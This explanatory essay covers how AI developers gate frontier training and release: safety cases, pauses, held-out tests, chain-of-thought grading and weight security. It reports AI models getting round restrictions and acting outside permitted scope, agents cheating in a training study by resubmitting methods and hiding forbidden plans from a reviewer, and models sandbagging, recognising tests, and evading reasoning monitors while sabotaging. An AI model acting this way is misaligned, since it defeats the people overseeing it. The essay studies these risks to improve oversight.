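After the September stop, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a given setting. OpenAI treats safety cases as a long-term goal and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

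In the invented hacking case, the developer's main claim might be that continuing the run will not cause serious harm outside the company. Its supporting claims could be that the environment contains the model and that the monitor stops the model if it escapes. The evidence could be that checkpoints spent 1,000 sessions attacking the environment and escaped once, and that the monitor detected 97 of 100 staged escapes. These figures suggest that about 3 sessions in 100,000 would end in an undetected escape, but only if the two protections fail independently. A fault that opened the network and disabled the monitor's logs would invalidate the calculation. A good safety case has to explain why such a fault is unlikely, because test scores alone cannot show this.

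OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment, monitoring and incident investigation. The Indian Express reports that they advise developers to check training tasks both by hand and with AI agents, so that models aren't rewarded for exploiting faults in the tasks. They also advise storing records of the agents' activity so that nobody can alter them later, which is essential for investigating incidents. An alarm should reach a person on call and automatically pause the run before it causes harm.

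How well the proposal would work depends on what a safety case is for. British regulators introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the name but not much of the method. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written theirs for deployment, arguing that a finished model is safe because testers found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with an airliner, which is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design. Test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

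Feakins and colleagues were criticizing earlier work such as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. They found that such work contains little about development in practice. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this criticism, because developers would provide evidence while they can still change the training tasks, scoring and containment. Early evidence is useful because a faulty training task is easier to fix than a model that has finished training with dangerous tendencies.

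They also argue that separate safety cases for separate stages hide the connections between the stages, which is a stronger objection to the proposal. OpenAI's guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment. Suppose a change in RL makes a model more capable but its written reasoning harder to follow, and therefore harder to monitor. The change might be acceptable under the training case because the model has no internet access. The weaker monitoring becomes a serious problem only later, when staff give the model access to company systems. One continuous safety case would already include the problem, whereas with separate cases somebody has to remember to add it to the later one.

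Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", where staff write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. This risk grew in November, when OpenAI began to require an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Control Room can refuse output to a job without approval, so researchers cannot simply skip the requirement. But the software cannot check whether the argument is sound, and a company that runs many jobs may be tempted to approve nearly identical documents. Greenblatt, a critic of safety cases, suggests that developers concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a safety case properly consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

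The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can explain why a wing holds by calculating the forces on it, and AI developers have no such calculation. Tests will therefore have to support more of the safety argument than they would in aviation. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its setting. They are right about the argument as a whole, but a few conditions can still be fixed, such as a minimum detection rate for the monitor.

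### From research to internal use

Reviewers at OpenAI ask whether a model's combined protections are sufficient for its capabilities and the access it will have, both before internal use and before release, according to the company's November account. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but this wording leaves open which decisions reach either body.

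The review needs different evidence once a model leaves research. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's alignment, so it relies heavily on containment and trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use the model for practical work, they can give it access to the wider internet and the company's messages, code and internal systems, as IT Home reports. Evidence that the model could not escape from a sealed environment is then of little use for judging the risk. The review has to rely more on tests of whether the model respects restrictions when it could break them, and on monitoring for data theft or attempts to bypass security.

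Evaluations at this gate can miss a problem that soon appears in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. Earlier models would usually stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction. This one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its permitted environment. OpenAI's existing evaluations missed these failures, which appeared while a limited group of staff used the model. The company paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations and improve the model's alignment.

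OpenAI concluded that developers should combine tests with limited, monitored use and keep the ability to pause or withdraw the model. This is reasonable for problems that emerge slowly over long tasks, since a short test gives the model few chances to go wrong. However, the developer then learns about some failures by letting them happen on its own systems. The method is therefore safe only if the first failure is unlikely to be catastrophic, and reviewers have to establish that before anyone gets access.

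Somebody must also have the authority to withdraw a model. Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a research organisation, examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed about their internal use of AI agents. They found no publicly named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). They did find a named role that can approve temporary use before an audit is complete, but none that can reverse the approval. The companies may have assigned these powers privately. OpenAI's August announcement has since identified the teams that must respond to its monitor's alarms, but it does not specify who can withdraw a model for other reasons.

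The Oxford and SaferAI researchers also pointed out that a monitor may be out of date on the day a new model arrives, because the model behaves differently from its predecessor and the monitor still applies rules that suited the older one. A developer could reduce this problem by testing the monitor on recorded behaviour from the new model's training before staff get access to the model.

### Before release

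Releasing a model adds the risk of misuse, so the developer needs evidence that its protections work against determined users, as well as evidence about the model itself. OpenAI used both kinds in its September decision on Astra. It had already concluded that Astra had critical hacking abilities, so it had to show that malicious users could not readily exploit the model and that the model would not carry out unauthorised attacks by itself.

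Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where users tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one request in twelve still got through, OpenAI added further filters, stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and monitoring across conversations. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking functions.

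OpenAI used the July break-in to design a test of Astra's own behaviour. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation the agents were working on at the time and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer refused an action Astra had requested, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal.

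These results are strong compared with the older model's, but they have the usual limits of clean trials. Astra might also have recognised the traps, and a test modelled on the last incident may not resemble the next one. As a further safeguard, OpenAI released Astra with a monitor that pauses suspicious tasks in its ChatGPT and Codex apps until the user reviews them. When a customer's program calls the model, the monitor stops such tasks outright. The company warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the July pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks".

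OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In its November account, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back and said it was taking more time to meet its safety standards.

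On 1 September, OpenAI reported that the original Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope, and called it the company's most aligned model to date. Less than a month later, a successor was failing to stay within its authorised scope. Good alignment results for one version are therefore poor evidence about the next. The case also shows that a pre-release test can stop a commercially important product.

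### Anthropic's delays and how to check them

Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, The Next Web reports. By the end of the month, however, it had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This was narrower than OpenAI's two-week pause in RL, and it suits a developer that can tell which practice tasks are dangerous.

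On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay at an earlier stage of development. The company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. An Associated Press story on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, adds that he would extend the delay if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory.

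OpenAI's pauses in August and September responded to incidents. Anthropic's delay came before pre-training and before any known failure, so it could give security staff time to prepare for a model that did not yet exist. The condition for ending the delay is vague, which weakens it as a gate. Anthropic has not said publicly which attack its security must withstand by January, or which alignment result would justify starting.

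Anthropic also announced an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow a cycle in which each model helps to build a stronger one with less and less human guidance. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the waits would total 56 days, but researchers could presumably keep using the previous model during them. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

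Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that outsiders cannot verify any of this. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the company itself decides when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, a distinction on which the waiting period depends. Some work could be both, since a method for training more honest agents could also make them more useful. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November.

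Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which said that it had postponed pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A company that makes a false statement in a prospectus runs a legal risk, so Tech Trenches itself accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. Amodei argues that the delay puts Anthropic at a real disadvantage, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

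The prospectus makes it more believable that the delay happened, but it does not show that the time was well spent. To judge that, an outsider would need the dated training plan, the computing cluster's records, the security tests from before and after the delay, and a log of which research projects used the new model during the 14 days. Evaluators with employee-like access could inspect these records, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. The objection is strong against an announcement alone, but weaker if independent evaluators have been free to check the announcement and report what they find.

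A developer that waits alone may also fall behind competitors that do not. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, was meant to address this problem. When a model failed a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, its developer would pause certain work and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. All would resume only after taking adequate precautions and reaching set safety thresholds. In the simplest version, the pause is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic instead made their decisions separately, at different times and under conditions each set for itself.

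## What happens when evaluation results are used to train the model?

A developer that stops a training run after a failed test still has a faulty model. Engineers can use the failed test to work out what to repair, but the test is useful only as long as its result indicates how the model behaves elsewhere. If training changes the model's behaviour only in the test, the fault remains and the test no longer detects it.

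### Four responses to a failed test

Suppose a developer tests a checkpoint of a coding model on 200 programming tasks. In 30 of them, the model reports that its program works, although it never ran the program. The developer can fix the cause of this behaviour, add training examples that discourage it, return to an earlier checkpoint, or look for another checkpoint that passes.

To fix the cause, engineers search the training tasks and find a set in which the scorer rewards a report of success without checking the program. They repair the scorer and, because the checkpoint has already learned the habit, retrain from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. This removes the fault if they found the right cause. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has the impression that developers' staff usually blame bad behaviour on a few obvious faults in the data, and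 worries that they have an incentive to do so. If hundreds of training tasks each reward a little dishonesty, repairing one scorer will change little.

Adding examples is quicker and keeps the progress made so far. Engineers might write 2,000 examples in which a model admits that it has not run its program. The model may learn to be honest about its work, or it may learn to add an admission whenever a task resembles the examples. It would pass the test either way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

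Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes whatever the model has learned since. If engineers then resume training with the same tasks and scoring, the unwanted habit will probably come back. The earlier checkpoint may also have a weaker form of the habit that the test does not detect.

Looking for another checkpoint that passes the evaluation does not repair the model. It helps if some checkpoints are less faulty than others, but if they all share the fault, as in the earlier example of five equally faulty checkpoints, the developer is only picking one that passed by luck.

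### When added training carries over

Added examples can teach a model more than how to pass a test. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models broadly safer and harder to manipulate* that OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of data showing "beneficial traits" into ordinary RL. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception, honesty and health advice. It improved on the health benchmarks even when the researchers left all health and science data out of the training, so it cannot simply have memorised the answers.

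A second case is the model that kept trying to get round restrictions when OpenAI used it internally. Engineers found that it was worse at remembering its instructions over long tasks, and after they trained it to remember them, it stayed aligned for longer. OpenAI also reported, without giving figures, that improving the model on tests built from real failures made it behave more safely in use. The memory training probably worked because it addressed a cause of the misbehaviour. Training on examples of a model politely stopping at a barrier might have taught it only to be polite.

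### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents train models directly against test scores and then checked whether the improvement was real. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs).

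Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

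share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 closes 40% of the gap to a score of 1. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third has an average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents could not succeed by training for a single benchmark. The rule mattered because when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

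Chen and colleagues took several other precautions against overfitting, which is when a model learns the test instead of the behaviour the test is meant to measure. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the questions, and they submitted trained models to a separate evaluator. A monitor read the agents' code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the answers of a stronger model. Each agent had to describe its method before training and could not change the description after seeing the score. Chen and colleagues also held out one benchmark per fault, never mentioned it to the agents, and used the operating system to block access to its data.

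For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues used the held-out scores to choose which leading methods to study further, so those scores were no longer independent evidence about the chosen methods. They got independent evidence from Petri, an automated audit that they had not used to choose methods. It puts a model through conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every fault and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is strong evidence that the training changed behaviour outside the tests the agents had optimised for.

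The winning scores are probably too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. If chance typically moves a score by 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods will look about 5 points better than it is. The agents beat the best ideas of 28 human safety researchers on all seven faults the humans worked on, but the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to hide it from the reviewer. None of these other attempts reached the top three, and no cheating attempt became a reported result.

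In the study's final, more realistic experiment, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models. However, Chen and colleagues rejected any version that became more aware of being in a test or refused more harmless requests.

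They did not check whether the repairs survive the long period of further RL that many models go through next. Their method also works only on faults that somebody already knows how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that people find hard to supervise. On these tasks, automated researchers could make systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, and the developer would wrongly conclude that its next model was safe.

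### Models that recognise a test

Hiding the questions does not help if the model can tell that it is being tested. In earlier joint work, Apollo Research and OpenAI saw o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, occasionally remark that a task looked like a test of alignment, and found that such remarks affected how often it misbehaved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for the origin of this habit in a part of o3's RL training that came before any safety training and was meant only to improve capabilities. During this period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

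A model can become test-aware even if its developer never trains it on the tests. A likely reason is that RL rewards a model for working out what will score well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call all reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the task itself "metagaming", and this increased on capability tests as well. In one test, metagaming rose while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase was not simply due to the model writing more.

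Alignment training had mixed effects on metagaming. In one test, where the model was tempted to falsify safety logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the late stage of capability training and release, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had learned to pass the test without writing down why. In another test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. Metagaming in that test rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

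Turning failures from real use into new tests, as OpenAI did with its long-running model, carries a risk because a developer can only collect the failures it catches. If a model behaves well when it expects monitoring and badly when it does not, training on the caught failures may reinforce that pattern.

Evaluation awareness also makes the evidence about Astra harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore does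 not explain the improvement, although unexpressed awareness might.

Apollo Research tested Astra for three days and found that the model wrote about being tested far more often in Apollo's own scenarios, in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these scenarios were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI accepts that a test in which the model reasons about its scoring can be treated much like a test that leaked into the training data.

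### Why graders should not read the reasoning

These findings all depend on models writing down what they are thinking, which they may stop doing if training penalises it. During RL, an automated grader could read a model's chain of thought along with its answer and give a low score whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat. The model can then raise its score by not cheating, or by cheating without writing down the plan. RL strengthens whichever change earns more reward, and hiding the plan may be easier to learn, which would explain OpenAI's earlier finding about hidden intent.

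If graders see only the model's actions and answers, the chain of thought remains a kind of held-out evidence. In May 2026, OpenAI restated that it aims not to grade chains of thought during RL, because it expects that enough of this grading would make them less useful for monitoring. It restated the aim because an automated search of its past training runs had found that it accidentally broke it by giving graders access to the reasoning of several released models.

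OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly agrees. OpenAI had shown that giving graders access to the reasoning did not measurably change their scores, and that its general measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood's reviewer said these results removed about 80% of his added concern.

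The reviewer was still unsure about rare but important statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts by one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those attempts and got a lower score each time. That would be 15 of every million attempts, too few to change an average, but in a very large training run they might be enough to teach the model never to mention the subject. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. Outsiders cannot work out how strong the pressure was because OpenAI keeps the size of its training runs secret.

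Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale. A technical error in the training of Claude Mythos exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation. The error also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which had already had a smaller error of this kind. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the smaller error. That criticism seems fair, since a rule against grading the reasoning does little good if nobody checks whether the graders have access to it.

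### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Avoiding direct grading of a model's chain of thought may not be enough to ensure that it reveals misbehaviour. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of the chain of thought took place in Astra's training, yet Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's does. Much of the difference comes from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Astra can also do more without written reasoning.

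OpenAI also measured how well Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Testers gave it questions along with an instruction about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens, or fragments of text), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, testers told Astra to think about anything except the question, and it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Astra's ability to control its reasoning grew during RL, and OpenAI does not yet know why.

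When testers told Astra to sabotage company systems and hide it, Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. A specialised monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that, without such instructions, it breaks restrictions less often than its predecessor. But those evaluations partly rely on its reasoning, so they are also weaker now that its reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

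### Indirect pressure on the reasoning

Redwood Research describes two ways training can put pressure on a model's reasoning even when no grader sees it. When RL rewards a certain style in the model's answers, that style can spill over into its reasoning. Developers also train new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model can inherit reasoning that was already hard to monitor. Redwood considers it very plausible that both matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of reasoning at OpenAI.

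Developers may themselves add to the pressure on a model to produce reasoning that looks clean. Apollo Research describes a team that notices alarming statements in a model's reasoning and trains it on examples of more pleasant reasoning. The team looks again, finds something else and adds more examples, stopping only when the reasoning looks clean. Each step may be reasonable, but Apollo argues that after enough rounds the process is hard to distinguish from training directly against the chain of thought.

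Repeating repairs until the signs of a fault disappear is dangerous because each round is another chance to hide the fault. Suppose each round has a 20% chance of removing the fault, a 20% chance of hiding it, and a 60% chance of changing nothing. After one round, the chance of a hidden fault is 20%. If the team continues until the signs disappear, up to five rounds, the signs will be gone about 92% of the time and a hidden fault will remain about 46% of the time. Half of the clean results therefore conceal a fault, however many rounds the team runs, and the team cannot tell which half. A repair aimed at the cause, such as correcting the scorer, improves the odds because it is more likely to remove the fault than to hide it.

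### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to use held-out tests. For Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in its standard jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. It also built some alignment tests only after training had finished. In one of these, the model ran into a barrier, such as a denied login, while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. This suggests that Astra's training carried over to new situations but did not eliminate the fault.

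A held-out test loses some of its independence each time the developer changes the model because of the result. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmark to choose a method, so they then needed Petri for a more independent check. Developers therefore need a supply of new tests, including at least one that they don't use until they have made their last change. Even that test can give a misleading result if the model recognises it.

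Tests are easier to keep secret when a separate team builds and runs them and tells the training team only whether the model passed. But even a pass or fail result gives information to anyone who can submit many times, as the agents did when they resubmitted unchanged methods. The testing team therefore has to limit the number of submissions and count them all.

Records can help outside reviewers judge the pressure that builds up over many repairs. Apollo Research wants developers to record what they observed and what they did about it each time they add data or return to an earlier checkpoint. Reviewers could check these records later. A record showing one corrected scorer would be more reassuring than one showing twelve rounds of added examples, even if both models passed the same final test. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how many such repairs are too many.

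Developers can also examine the training data, including the model's own attempts during RL. A special test can show that a model is willing to fake good behaviour, but only the training records can show whether it did so in tasks where it earned a reward. That would be worse, because training would have strengthened the deception. OpenAI has begun to report some of this, and found that written metagaming increased slightly during Astra's training, by different amounts in different datasets. Developers have to search from the start of training, because a search for written metagaming will miss a model that has stopped writing it down.

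## How do evaluation results set security requirements?

A thief who copies a model's weights gets its full capability without the safeguards. So when a model scores higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, its developer has to protect the weights better, even if the model behaves well.

Using a stolen model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy roughly 150 million words. The developer also cannot take a stolen model back, and RAND knew of at least one leading model that had already leaked irreversibly.

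A model that is good at hacking could also attack the developer's own defences. OpenAI warns that such a model might get past the systems that confine and monitor it, which would make it harder for the company to track every other risk. A high hacking score therefore means that the weights are more attractive to thieves and the existing defences are less dependable.

### RAND's five security levels

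How much security a developer needs depends on whom it wants to keep out. RAND therefore defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attackers that a system at that level is likely to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. In the table, the SL5 measures come from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a later proposal that builds on RAND's definition.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
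|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, standard security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Very few people with access, software that makes copying the weights hard |
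| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Facilities, hardware and staffing planned years ahead |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. RAND then generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack it stops. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but much less about states, so there is less evidence behind the upper levels. RAND also thought its estimates might be too low, because states can hide their best methods for years.

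The estimates give the chance that a single operation succeeds. If seven groups independently try an attack that has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. A model with a dangerous capability will probably attract more attempts than an ordinary one, so the same defences give it less protection.

The step from SL2 to SL3 is especially important because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level. Cutting access and requiring two-person approval, as in the invented hacking case, are typical SL3 measures, but they don't bring the company up to SL3 if a thief can still get in through a supplier's software or an unlocked data centre.

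A developer's security level can also drop while its defences stay the same. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources. Defences that stopped a criminal group in 2024 may fail once the group has a model that finds software flaws for it.

Protecting the weights is not enough if a competitor or a hostile state can learn how to train a similar model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to this knowledge, with 44 possible attacks and five security levels of its own. It is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and because someone can pass some of it on in a short conversation, which limits on outgoing data cannot prevent.

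### From capability thresholds to security controls

OpenAI links security to two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High model as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model as one that could open unprecedented new routes. A model can reach High by helping novices create known biological weapons, by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by assisting OpenAI's researchers as much as a skilled research engineer would. In all three cases OpenAI must apply its High security controls, and in the third these controls are the only requirement.

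Under the OpenAI framework's High controls, staff get access only to what their jobs require, several people approve changes to critical systems, security staff watch for incidents around the clock, and outside auditors check the controls regularly. OpenAI added in a May 2026 document that it encrypts unreleased weights, limits how quickly anyone can query them, and screens employees. Neither document specifies how strong an attacker the controls should stop.

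*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, objects that nobody can judge OpenAI's security level from principles like these. The criticism is fair, because companies at SL2 and SL4 could both truthfully claim to restrict access and monitor their systems. OpenAI has good reason to keep the details of its defences secret, but it could still name the class of attacker they should withstand.

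Google DeepMind sets its security recommendations by referring directly to RAND's levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly at SL2 for models that give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate it. Outsiders can therefore see what the defences are meant to stop and what they leave out. SL2, for example, does not cover insiders, so a dishonest employee might still be able to steal a model dangerous enough to cross the biological threshold.

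Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of deployment safeguards and security controls. It applied these protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with biological weapons, although it had not established this. The security controls were meant to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that targeted the company specifically.

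One of the ASL-3 controls limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. This works because a frontier model's weights are so large. If they take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second, copying them out takes about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit does little to stop someone who can carry away a disk, so it has to be combined with physical security and controls on insiders.

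Anthropic's 2026 policy loosened the link between capability and security. Under the old policy, a model that reached a capability threshold had to meet a specified security standard. The new policy relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Outsiders can still compare the plans with what Anthropic does, but a missed security target no longer stops work automatically. Anthropic may still choose to wait, as it did when it postponed pre-training its next model partly to secure the weights.

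OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its own requirements for a capability if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. The rule makes some sense because a thief gains little from stealing an ability that is freely available elsewhere, but it also means that one company's carelessness could lead another to weaken its protections.

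### Astra becomes OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 6 August that year, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and it announced this the next day. It paused work that did not meet its new security standard, improved the protection and encryption of the weights, tightened limits on network access and increased monitoring. It also planned to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that would test Astra, because a tester with weak security could undo OpenAI's precautions.

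These measures extended to unfinished versions of the model. By the time of Astra's release, OpenAI was encrypting its checkpoints. This makes sense because a checkpoint saved halfway through RL may already have most of the finished model's hacking ability and usually has fewer safeguards.

OpenAI had prepared less in writing. In its 2025 framework, it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote that it had defined stronger requirements in the weeks after the July break-in and had started to implement them. It therefore worked out much of its Critical standard when it already had a model that might need it.

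On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Developers had disclosed these flaws only between June and August. Astra still ran code of its choice far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

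Experts then tested Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that took control of the computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are strong evidence that Astra met the threshold. However, the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and OpenAI described only a few, so the company had to judge how far the ability would extend to others.

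The published V8 results also come from Astra with special access for security work, rather than in its default form. This is the right version to test when deciding how to protect the model against theft, because the default restrictions would not constrain a thief.

### Restricted access for defenders

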